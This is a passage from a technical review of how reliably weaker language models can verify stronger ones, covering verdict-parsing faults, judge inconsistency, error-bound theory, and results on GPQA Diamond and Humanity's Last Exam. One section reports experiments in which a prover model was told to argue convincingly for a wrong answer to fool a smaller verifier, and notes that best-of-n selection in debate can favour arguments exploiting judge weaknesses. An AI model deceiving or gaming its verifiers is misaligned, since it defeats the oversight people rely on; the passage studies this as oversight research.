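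A misreading can be worse than a missing verdict because it looks like a valid result. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched each verdict for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Since the second word contains the first, the program recorded every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". For a very small model, it counted 190 correct answers, 10 retractions and no incorrect answers. The researchers noticed the error only because they had read some of the wrong answers.

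Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe a similar problem in a debate between judges. If their program could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded "A", and if it could not read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B debated the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. The program did not log these substitutions, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from unreadable verdicts in the first round.

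### Verdicts that change although the evidence does not

A checker can give different verdicts on the same evidence even when the material arrives intact and the program reads its output correctly. These differences are judgement errors, but someone who sees only the final verdicts can't distinguish them from message faults. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates changes between identical runs from systematic bias, sensitivity to wording, and disagreement between judges.

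Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 questions, then repeated the test unchanged. She used temperature zero, a setting meant to remove chance from a model's output. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the questions. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. They were concentrated in close cases. The outcome changed in 43.4% of comparisons that another run had scored as an exact tie, compared with about 5% of the clearest ones. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases in a test of conversational answers.

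Different instructions can change even more verdicts. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, 41.6% of the outcomes changed, mostly from wins to ties. The new verdicts were also more repeatable, with only 5.6% changing on a second run, but a verifier can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

Bellibatlu and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by giving each of 25 judges two versions of the same request, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". They ran each version twice and subtracted the disagreement between runs of the same version from the disagreement between versions. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when judges rated a summary from one to five. This subtraction can make an erratic judge look robust. Suppose one judge gives the same answer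 95% of the time when the wording is repeated and 85% of the time when it changes, while another does so 70% and 68% of the time. The second loses only two points to rewording but is less dependable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results for judges whose answers to repeated wording match less than 90% of the time.

In debate, the judge reads two competing answers, and their order can affect the verdict. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order in a test designed to mislead judges, 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts changed, as did between 11.7% and 14.7% of those from the stronger MiniMax models. Unlike chance variation, an order effect can recur on every run. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always prefers the first answer would be perfectly consistent across identical runs.

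### A check with two sources of error

Suppose a message fault flips the result of a check with probability 0.05, the verifier makes a judgement error with probability 0.10, and the two are independent. The result is wrong if exactly one of them happens, because two flips cancel out. The probability of a wrong result is therefore

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14.

If all five sub-claims of an answer must pass and the checks are independent, the verifier accepts a true answer with probability 0.86⁵, or 47%. It accepts an answer with one false sub-claim with probability 0.86⁴ × 0.14, or 7.7%. Eliminating only the message faults would raise the probability of accepting a true answer to 59%, and eliminating only the judgement errors would raise it to 77%.

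If a wrong answer contains only one false sub-claim, a longer list of sub-claims does not make acceptance stronger evidence that the answer is correct. The verifier is about six times as likely to accept the true answer as the wrong one (0.86 ÷ 0.14), however many other sub-claims there are, because it is equally likely to accept those in either answer. With ten sub-claims, as in the school-trip calculation, it would accept the true answer 22% of the time and the wrong answer (£11) 3.6% of the time.

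In practice, when a message fault stops a program from reading a verdict, the result depends on the program's fallback rule, so the fault doesn't necessarily flip it. The table uses the same two probabilities and varies only what the program records after a fault.

| Record after a message fault | True answer accepted | Answer with one false sub-claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the verifier's decision | 47% | 7.7% |
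| Rejection | 46% | 5.1% |
| Acceptance | 61% | 9.7% |

Defaulting to rejection is safer where false acceptance is the main danger, but it counts every formatting problem against the prover. Published tests use both rejection and acceptance as defaults. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* counted an unreadable verdict as a fail, but counted a case as a pass when two runs of the judge disagreed, which happened in about 2% of cases.

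The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a difficult question can lead the prover to give a poor reply and the verifier to misjudge it. A message fault may also do damage only where the verifier is weak. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, gave models a speech recording with a wrong label that supposedly came from a specialist program. When the label named the wrong emotion, the accuracy of Gemini-3-Flash fell from 47% to 10%. When the label named the wrong language, the model still identified every language correctly, because it could recognise them from the recording.

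### Guarantees when replies and checks can fail

Zhang and colleagues do not assume independence. They use limits that must hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Their verifier is a person, but the same mathematics applies to a model that meets the conditions. The theory needs three numbers:

- *a* is the minimum probability that an honest prover with a true claim gives an adequate reply, meaning a truthful one with enough detail to pass the check.
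- *c* is the minimum probability that the verifier carries out the check correctly, given the reply it has received.
- *q* is the ideal false-pass bound, the maximum probability that a false claim passes a check that the verifier carries out correctly.

A check of matrix multiplication that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 shows how a value of *q* can be derived. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives the table *C*. The verifier picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bt*) with *Ct*, which takes much less work than multiplying *A* by *B*. If *C* contains a wrong entry, one digit of *t* multiplies it, and whatever the other digits are, at most one of that digit's two possible values can hide the error. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most one half, so *q* = 0.5.

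The verifier is certain to catch a false claim only if it carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the error. Together these have a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*), so a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This combined bound covers the worst case, in which every mistake by the verifier lets the false claim pass. With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.9, the bound is 0.55. It does not depend on *a*, because a prover defending a false claim can give any reply.

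The verifier keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by the combined bound, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The verifier accepts once the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable probability of false acceptance. If *δ* is 5%, the threshold is 20. A question that only asks for clarification uses up a round without changing the score. If the rounds run out before the score reaches the threshold, the verifier rejects.

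The first theorem guarantees that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most *δ*, whatever strategy the prover uses. The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with £1. With a combined bound of 0.55, a passed check turns £1 into £1.82 and a failed check leaves nothing. A false claim passes at most 55% of the time, so the gambler has at most £1 on average after the bet. Later bets do not raise the average either, whatever has happened so far. If the gambler stopped at £20 and got there more than 5% of the time, the average would be more than £1, so the chance of reaching £20 is at most 5%. This argument is a case of Ville's inequality, and it holds even when the prover adapts its replies and the verifier chooses its questions based on them.

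The score is not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a verifier with a 5% target reviews 1,000 claims, of which only 10 are true. The theorem allows it to accept about 50 of the 990 false claims on average, while it can accept at most 10 true ones. The guarantee covers only one fixed claim at a time. If a prover submits ten false answers in a row, each with its own review, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one could be as high as 50%.

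The second theorem concerns an honest prover with a true claim. If *K* passes are enough to reach the threshold and the verifier has time for *K* rounds, the verifier accepts with probability at least (*ac*)ᴷ. In each round, the prover gives an adequate reply with probability at least *a*, and the verifier then carries out the check correctly with probability at least *c*. If both happen in all *K* rounds, every check passes and the score reaches the threshold. The probabilities can be multiplied even if the rounds aren't independent, because *a* and *c* are minimums that hold whatever happened earlier. If *a* and *c* vary between rounds, the lower bound is the product of their values across all *K* rounds.

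Earlier work was more optimistic. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, Zhang and Sedoc (2025) modelled the exchange with an idealised "Effective Verifier". Sedoc and colleagues state that, over *T* rounds, this verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 1 − *p*ᵀ, where *p* is the chance of a further challenge in each round, and a false claim with probability at most *q*ᵀ. Both error bounds shrink exponentially with the number of rounds. If *p* and *q* are both 0.5, ten rounds reduce each bound to about one in a thousand.

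Under the formula for true claims, a claim can fail only if the verifier is still asking questions when time runs out. Sedoc and colleagues already warned that such guarantees do not carry over to language models, which may reject sound arguments. In the later theory, a poor reply or a checking mistake can lead to rejection in any round, so adding rounds reduces false acceptance but makes true claims more likely to be rejected. With *a* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.9, a true claim that must pass ten rounds is guaranteed only a 21% chance of acceptance.

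### How many checks a review can include

The next table shows the guarantees for *q* = 0.5, *c* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.95.

| Checks passed | Evidence score | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 55% | 86% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 30% | 73% |
| 3 | 6.0 | 17% | 63% |
| 4 | 10.9 | 9.2% | 53% |
| 5 | 19.9 | 5.03% | 46% |
| 6 | 36.1 | 2.8% | 39% |

With a target of 5%, the verifier needs six passes, because the score after five is just below 20. The theory then guarantees only a 39% chance that the verifier accepts a true claim. The actual rate could be higher, since a verifier that makes a mistake may still accept a true claim.

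Some improvements help much more than others. Each row below the first changes one input and keeps the 5% target.

| Inputs | Passes needed | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.5, *c* = 0.9, *a* = 0.95 | 6 | 39% |
| Every honest reply adequate (*a* = 1) | 6 | 53% |
| Every check carried out correctly (*c* = 1) | 5 | 77% |
| Check exposes more errors (*q* = 0.1) | 2 | 73% |

Better execution reduces both the risk in each round and the number of rounds, while better replies reduce only the risk. A check that exposes more errors needs far fewer passes, but even a perfect one (*q* = 0) would need two when *c* = 0.9, because the verifier's own mistakes could still let through 10% of false claims after a single pass.

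Suppose a developer also wants the verifier to accept at least 80% of true claims. Zhang and colleagues call the review lengths that meet both targets the *effective region*. With the inputs in the first row, this region is empty, because the limit on false acceptance requires at least six checks and the limit on false rejection allows only one.

In one of their examples, the region runs from two checks to eleven. They assume that every honest reply is adequate, *q* is 0.2, and *c* starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 each round as the verifier tires. The targets are at most 10% false acceptance and at least 80% acceptance of true claims. One check is too few, because a false claim could pass 21% of the time. Two checks reduce this to 4.5% and still guarantee that the verifier accepts 97% of true claims. After eleven checks, the guarantee for true claims is just above 80%, and a twelfth would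 lower it below the target.

The region can also be very narrow. For a matrix check with targets of at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% acceptance of true claims, Zhang and colleagues find that only five checks meet both targets. With four checks, the bound on false acceptance is 6.5%, and with six, the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims falls below 90%. They use the same example to compare several small checks with one check of the whole claim.

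A reviewer's time also limits the number of checks, because more checks leave less effort for each. In a version of the model that includes this limit, reviews that meet both targets range from two to four checks with 20 units of total effort, and from two to ten with 180. The formula linking effort to reliability is an assumption, not based on measurements of people or models.

The theory is weakest on long lists of requirements. Suppose the conference schedule in Zhang and colleagues' example has ten sessions. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions must avoid both a room conflict and a speaker conflict. This gives 10 + 45 × 2 = 100 requirements. If only one fails, a random draw picks it with probability 1/100. With *c* = 0.9, the guaranteed chance of catching the failure is 0.009 per round, so each pass raises the score by less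 than 1%. Reaching a score of 20 takes 332 passed checks.

The organiser might prefer to follow up on suspicious entries. Zhang and colleagues allow this if the organiser still draws a random requirement with a fixed probability in every round. The prover sees only the question and can't tell whether it came from the random draw. But the follow-up questions aren't guaranteed to add evidence, so the review needs 1,663 passes if a fifth of the questions come from random draws.

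An organiser with time for 20 checks can never reach the threshold, so the protocol would reject every schedule. More time alone would not help. Even if every reply were adequate, the guaranteed probability of accepting a conflict-free schedule after 332 checks would be 0.9³³², which is practically zero. To guarantee 80%, the verifier could make only about one mistake in 1,300 checks. A program that compares session times can achieve that, but language models are far less reliable on harder material. In *Hard2Verify*, for example, gpt-oss-120B rejected 5% of correct steps, though those steps came from olympiad mathematics, which is much harder to check than two session times.

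If the verifier made no mistakes, checking each of the 100 requirements once would show whether the schedule has a conflict. With *c* = 0.9, it could miss a single conflict 10% of the time. The main problem is that one mistaken objection is enough to reject the schedule, so the guaranteed probability of passing a conflict-free schedule would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

### Why average error rates do not supply the bounds

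The theorems take *a*, *c* and *q* as given. The structure of the task can supply *q*, as in the matrix check or a random draw from a complete list of requirements. If the organiser's list omits a requirement, the bound does not cover violations of it. The other two numbers are harder to justify. *c* has to hold for every reply a prover might give, including a truthful one worded so that the verifier is more likely to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues state that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is not evidence for such a bound. Their tests with language models do not estimate the three numbers, because the verifier ran no prescribed checks and kept no evidence score.

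Two verifiers with the same false acceptance rate can give very different results when checks are repeated. Suppose both accept 10% of the false claims in a test set. The first accepts any false claim with probability 10%, independently each time. The second always accepts one kind of false claim, which makes up 10% of the set, and rejects all others. If a claim must pass five checks in a row, the first verifier accepts one false claim in 100,000, while the second still accepts one in ten. For this reason, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the probability of false acceptance as a property of each case and not as a constant of the verifier.

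Gupta and Joshi collect evidence that average error rates can be far below the worst case. In one study they cite, verifiers judged responses that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, but the worst case across all the models tested was 95.1%. In another study, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger. A rate measured on a weaker prover's answers would therefore not have been a valid bound for the stronger one.

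Even a verifier's average error rate can be hard to estimate. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), a calibration method using 300 cases estimated Llama-3-8B's false acceptance rate accurately but underestimated its false rejection rate by about 53 percentage points. Mistral-7B erred in the other direction, with an actual false acceptance rate of about 71%. The study covered only three model families, but it gives a good reason not to apply one verifier's error rate to another without retesting.

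## Accept and reject verdicts in tests with real models

Worst-case bounds are hard to justify when the verifier is a language model, so Sedoc and colleagues ran the exchange with real models and counted how often the accepted answers were right. In their protocol, Prover-Verifier Deliberation, the prover supports its answer to a multiple-choice question with three to five sub-claims. The verifier usually has up to twelve turns to accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest sub-claim. Neither model has special training for its role. The verifier does not see the prover's private reasoning, and it is told to accept reasoning that is sound and consistent and to reject if it finds a logical flaw, a factual error or a contradiction.

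A system using the protocol would report only the answers accepted without revision and withhold the others or pass them to a stronger checker. The prover can rewrite its sub-claims during the exchange as long as it keeps the same option. The verifier can accept on its first turn, so it accepts some answers without asking a question.

In one published run, the question was how to design a quick diagnostic test for a retrovirus, whose genes consist of RNA. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right option, which involved sequencing a DNA copy of the RNA. One of its sub-claims was that the RNA must be copied into DNA before sequencing. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. The prover conceded this and kept its answer, now claiming that copying first was the established method for diagnostic work. It cited no source for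 the new claim, but the verifier accepted it.

The published results count only verdicts on answers, so they don't reveal how many sub-claims the verifiers judged correctly.

### Results on GPQA Diamond

The main test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that the set contains only questions that two experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Guessing would score 25%.

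Zhang and the same two colleagues later sorted the runs by whether the prover's initial answer was right. The table shows how many right and wrong answers the verifier accepted without revision.

| Prover | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Ratio of the two rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 4.5 (2.2 to 9.0) |
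| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 12 (3.1 to 48) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.8) |

The last column divides the acceptance rate for right answers by the rate for wrong ones. Its intervals use the standard approximation for a ratio of two proportions. The higher the ratio, the more strongly an acceptance counts in favour of an answer. At a ratio of 1, acceptance carries no information, and below 1 it counts against the answer. Before the check, the odds that Sonnet's answer was right were 151 to 47, or about 3.2 to 1. An acceptance multiplies those odds by 4.5, raising them to about 14 to 1, or a 93.5% chance that the answer is right.

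The high accuracy of accepted answers is partly due to the prover. Of the answers that Flash-Lite accepted, 97.3% were right, but 96% of all Gemini 3.1 Pro's initial answers were right. The eight wrong answers are too few to measure how well Flash-Lite catches errors. Both successful verifiers also withheld many right answers. Haiku did not accept 90 answers in their original form, and 50 of those were right.

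The two papers mainly report a different measure, the *gap*, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the others. It was 42.4 percentage points for Sonnet and Haiku (95% interval 31.0 to 53.5), 34.8 for the GPT pair (25.5 to 44.3) and 6.6 for the Gemini pair (−0.1 to 13.7). Haiku ranks above GPT-5.4-mini by the gap but below it by the ratio. The gap depends on how often the prover is right and, because it is calculated from final answers, on any changes the prover made under questioning. The ratio comes closer to measuring the verifier alone, although it still varies with how hard the questions are and how subtle the prover's mistakes are.

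GPT-5.4-mini was particularly strict in chemistry, where it accepted only 15 of 93 answers. All 15 were right, but so were 42 of the other 78 final answers. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that chemistry suits a weak verifier because one wrong sign or ratio can break a derivation, and a verifier can detect such an error without knowing the answer. This explanation would fit the results, but the counts do not show which errors led to the rejections.

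### Two sets of figures for the same pair

Sedoc and colleagues' main results for Sonnet and Haiku come from a different run than the later counts given above. In the main results, Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without revision, and 84.2% of those were right, while the later counts give 54.5% and 93.5%. An appendix to the earlier paper lists a second set of runs, labeled "clean", and the standard run in that set has the same percentages as the later counts. Sedoc and colleagues do not explain what "clean" means or what changed between the two runs.

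The main results correspond to 152 accepted answers, 24 of them wrong, compared with 108 accepted and 7 wrong in the clean run. The main results do not include the initial answers, so the runs can only be compared on final ones. On those, Haiku accepted 84% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones in the first run, a ratio of 1.6, compared with 5.0 in the clean run. Until someone explains the difference, the 4.5 in the table is better treated as the result of one run than as a stable property of this pair.

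### Results on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a much harder test, with 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. The researchers used 513 of its multiple-choice questions, and only 96 of Sonnet's initial answers were right. Haiku accepted 24 of those 96 (25%) and 134 of the 417 wrong answers (32%), a ratio of about 0.8. The answers Haiku accepted were therefore less likely to be right (15.2%) than Sonnet's initial answers overall (18.7%).

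The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.13, so the result is also consistent with acceptances carrying no information. The gap was −7.1 percentage points (interval −13.9 to +0.1). Haiku's verdicts were clearly much less useful than on GPQA Diamond, but the test does not show that they were worse than chance.

Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all. Zhang and colleagues call this one possible explanation. Testing this explanation would require records of what the verifier challenged, what evidence it received and what it checked.

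GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the same questions. Gemini accepted 158 of 215 right answers (73%) and 110 of 298 wrong ones (37%), so it accepted right answers at 2.0 times the rate of wrong ones (interval 1.7 to 2.4). Overall, 42% of answers were right, compared with 59% of those Gemini accepted. In mathematics, 77% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 28% of those it didn't accept. In engineering, accepted answers were right less often than the others (31% compared with 56%), but there were only 25 questions. This pair is weak evidence about how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one, because Sedoc and colleagues chose both models from the strongest available.

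They also report a 4.3-point gap for Claude Opus 4.6 checked by Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues leave that figure out because the records for this pair don't include answer changes, which are needed to identify the answers accepted without revision.

Some of Haiku's negative gap came from Sonnet correcting its answers during questioning. Sonnet's right answers rose from 96 to 103, and all the gains were in answers outside the group that Haiku accepted without revision. Scoring both groups on their initial answers shrinks the gap from −7.1 to −5.1 points. GPT-5.5's right answers also rose during questioning, from 215 to 234, but Sonnet's fell from 151 to 147 on GPQA Diamond.

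### Mistakes in the answer keys

These counts assume that the reference answers are right, but many in Humanity's Last Exam are not. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. They corrected 1,143, in some cases only in the worked explanation, and marked the other 689 as uncertain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 reference answers in physics were incorrect or physically impossible, though none of those questions was multiple-choice.

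Labelling mistakes that are unrelated to the verifier's decisions pull the ratio towards 1 but not past it, so they could make a good verifier look mediocre but could not by themselves produce Haiku's 0.8. If 15% of the GPT-5.5 answers labelled wrong were actually right, and Gemini accepted them as often as other right answers, Gemini's false acceptance rate would be 30% instead of 37%, and the ratio would rise from 2.0 to 2.4.

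GPQA Diamond has fewer doubtful questions. Recchia and colleagues marked seven of its 198 questions as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the original authors. But the result for Haiku depends on only seven accepted wrong answers. If three of those wrong answers turned out to be correct, the ratio would be 7.4 instead of 4.5.

### Provers told to defend a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested a prover that deliberately argued for a wrong answer instead of the one it thought best. They gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to defend a different option. They did not tell the verifier, Haiku 4.5, about this instruction. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%). In a second version, they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and said that the verifier was a smaller model. Haiku then accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference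 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.307).

Both rates are lower than the 15% of honest mistakes that Haiku accepted on the same test. One likely reason is that the honest mistakes came from questions Sonnet found hard, while the deceptive prover had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including easy ones. A fairer comparison would use only the 47 questions Sonnet got wrong. With so few honest mistakes, the difference could also be partly chance.

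A prover could exceed both rates. Even for the second prompt, the 95% interval extends to about 14%, and the 9.1% rate is an average over questions, not a worst case. The prover also had only one run per question. With ten independent tries at the same question, each with a 9.1% chance of success, it would succeed at least once 61% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, but a prover that learned from its failures might do even better.

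Both provers were also only following instructions, and nobody had selected or trained them to beat this verifier. Sedoc and colleagues warn that their protocol assumes an honest prover and that a strategic one could defeat it. *debate with self play best of n optimization* gives early evidence about the effects of selection. The experiments used Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker open models as judges, on programming, puzzles and formal proofs, and kept the best of several outputs. Selection made the debaters more accurate, but in some settings it favoured arguments that exploited the judge's weaknesses. Longer debates reduced this problem.

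### Agreement among repeated samples

*Self-consistency* is a simpler way to find reliable answers without a verifier, by asking the same model a question several times and checking whether its answers agree. Sedoc and colleagues sampled Sonnet 4.6 eight times on each GPQA Diamond question and treated an answer as reliable if all eight samples agreed. The table compares this with three deliberation runs, including one with a stricter prompt instructing Haiku to challenge by default. The ratios are based on final answers.

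| Method | Answers reported | Of these, right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight samples agree | 142 | 91.5% | 2.2 |
| Deliberation, main run | 152 | 84.2% | 1.6 |
| Deliberation, stricter prompt | 129 | 89.9% | 2.3 |
| Deliberation, clean run | 108 | 93.5% | 5.0 |

In the first three rows, deliberation has no clear advantage in reliability. The main run needed about three model calls per question instead of eight, but it reported twice as many wrong answers (24 versus 12). The stricter prompt needed about six calls and did roughly as well as self-consistency. Roughly half of those calls went to the smaller Haiku, so the saving is proportionally larger than the reduction in calls. The clean run looks better than all three, but there is no fair comparison for it, because the appendix's self-consistency figures (161 answers, 96.3% right) come from a version of Sonnet that had extra time to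 reason.

Sedoc and colleagues argue that whether an argument survives challenge predicts correctness, and whether the model repeats its answer does not. Their evidence is a comparison with Reflexion, in which a model criticises and revises its own work. Reflexion treated 93% of answers as stable, and these were only 4 points more accurate than the rest. But Reflexion's test of stability was much weaker than agreement among eight samples, which gave an accuracy gap of 29.0 points, almost the same as deliberation with the stricter prompt (29.1).

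The better argument for deliberation is that it catches different mistakes from self-consistency. All eight samples agreed on a wrong answer to 12 questions, and the stricter deliberation run withheld eight of these. That run accepted 13 wrong answers, and the samples disagreed on nine of those questions. Both methods approved 107 answers, of which 96.3% were right. But adding deliberation to self-consistency also withheld 27 right answers along with the eight mistakes. Twelve mistakes are also too few for a precise estimate.

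Using a separate verifier also seems to matter. When Sonnet played both roles within a single reply, 83.9% of accepted answers were right, about the same as with Haiku in the main run, but the gap fell from 32.0 points to 13.6. A clean run labelled "self-play", apparently with Sonnet questioning itself in separate conversations, accepted 118 right answers and seven wrong ones. Haiku also accepted seven wrong answers in its clean run, but 17 fewer right ones. In this comparison, using the weaker verifier lowered coverage but had little effect on accuracy.

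### Recognising failure without an answer key

Sedoc and colleagues claim that the protocol's results show when it can't be trusted. They call the collapse of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam a "ground-truth-free signal" that the verifier has reached the limit of its competence. But the gap is a difference between two accuracies, so calculating it requires the right answers, as Zhang and colleagues state in the later paper.

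A user without an answer key can still see how often the verifier accepts sub-claims, but in these tests that rate was a poor guide to how strongly an acceptance indicated that the sub-claim was correct.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Accepted without revision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 55% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 2.0 |
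| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 0.8 |

The best and the worst verifier had the two lowest acceptance rates. Haiku's rate fell from 55% on GPQA to 31% on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, but a verifier that still worked well would also accept fewer answers if more of them were wrong. If Haiku had kept its GPQA error rates, it would have accepted about 25% of Sonnet's answers on the harder test. A user who saw 31% would therefore have had no reason to suspect that the verdicts had become useless.

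The amount of questioning did not explain the gaps any better. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku averaged 1.7 rounds in the main run and Flash-Lite averaged 1.9, but Haiku's gap was 32.0 points and Flash-Lite's was 6.6.

A developer could instead have experts label a sample of questions from the intended use. But even the 513 labelled questions from Humanity's Last Exam were not enough to show whether Haiku's acceptance was evidence for or against an answer. With 50 questions and the same rates, the interval for the ratio would run from roughly 0.2 to 2.6. That would show that Haiku was doing worse than on GPQA Diamond, where the ratio was 4.5, but not whether its acceptance was still evidence that an answer was correct.

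## Repeating checks, adding verifiers and passing hard cases on

When one verdict from a weak verifier is poor evidence, a developer can ask the same verifier again, ask several different ones, or send the doubtful cases to a better checker. Repetition and extra verifiers reduce random errors but do little about systematic ones. Models from different companies share many of these systematic errors.

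### Voting rules

Suppose three verifiers each judge a sub-claim correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With five verifiers this rises to 84%, and with eleven to 92%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It holds only if each verifier is right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time.

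Weak verifiers can fall below that line on false claims even when their overall accuracy looks good. In *Hard2Verify*, Qwen3-8B accepted 62% of wrong steps. A majority vote of three independent verifiers with that error rate would accept 68%. The rates of accepting false claims and rejecting true ones therefore need separate calculations, and both depend on the voting rule as well as the number of votes. The table is for independent verifiers that each accept 30% of false claims and reject 10% of true ones.

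| Rule for accepting | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier decides | 30% | 10% |
| At least one of three accepts | 65.7% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three accept | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three accept | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Only the majority rule has both a lower false acceptance rate and a lower false rejection rate than a single verifier. Compared with a majority, requiring all three verifiers to accept lowers the false acceptance rate by 18.9 percentage points but raises the false rejection rate by 24.3 points, so more than a quarter of true claims are rejected. If half of all sub-claims are false, requiring all three is better when a false acceptance is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false rejection. If only 5% are false, a false acceptance has to be more than about 24 times as harmful.

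Some systems for checking mathematical proofs make this trade. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes one that runs its whole check several times and accepts a proof only if every run does. Extra runs can only add objections, so they catch more flawed proofs but also reject more valid ones. The system in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) checks the whole proof, then smaller and smaller parts. It drops a proof as soon as a check finds an error, so only the remaining proofs go through the later checks.

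A *minority veto* is less strict, rejecting an answer when a set number of judges, fewer than half, reject it. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested this rule as a remedy for lenient judges. The veto could not fully correct for leniency that all the judges shared, so the researchers also used labelled cases to estimate that leniency and adjust for it.

### Running the same verifier again

The simplest way to get more votes is to run one model several times. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 scores from the same verifier raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The study also found that a single run with finely graded scores did as well as 16 runs of a judge with coarse scores.

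Repeating a check can only strengthen the verifier's existing tendency. If a verifier is right about a particular claim in 60% of its runs, a majority of eleven runs is right 75% of the time. If it is right in 10% of its runs, the majority is almost never right.

A verdict can therefore become stable without becoming correct. *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how often a judge's verdict from one or more runs matched its majority verdict over 50 runs. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. It took about three runs to reach 90% and eleven to reach 95%.

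Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested repeated votes on a task much like checking single sub-claims. A judge model read a research report or a coding agent's log and decided whether it met one stated requirement. People labeled all 2,458 cases. The best models reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on reports and 89.4% on coding logs, while the small gpt-oss-20B reached 85.6% and 72.3%. Majority voting made the judges more reliable, but each extra vote added less than the one before.

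### Counting votes that are not independent

The gain from several votes depends on how often they go wrong together. Suppose there are *n* votes with the same error rate, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two are always wrong on the same cases. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *v* be the variance of that score. The variance of the average over *n* votes adds up *n* terms of size *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size *rv*, and divides the sum by *n*². The result is

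*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

An average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Even a tiny correlation limits the effective number of independent votes. With *r* = 0.01, 100 votes are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and 1,000 votes to about 91. As the number of votes *n* grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/*r*, which is 100 for *r* = 0.01 and 2.5 for *r* = 0.4.

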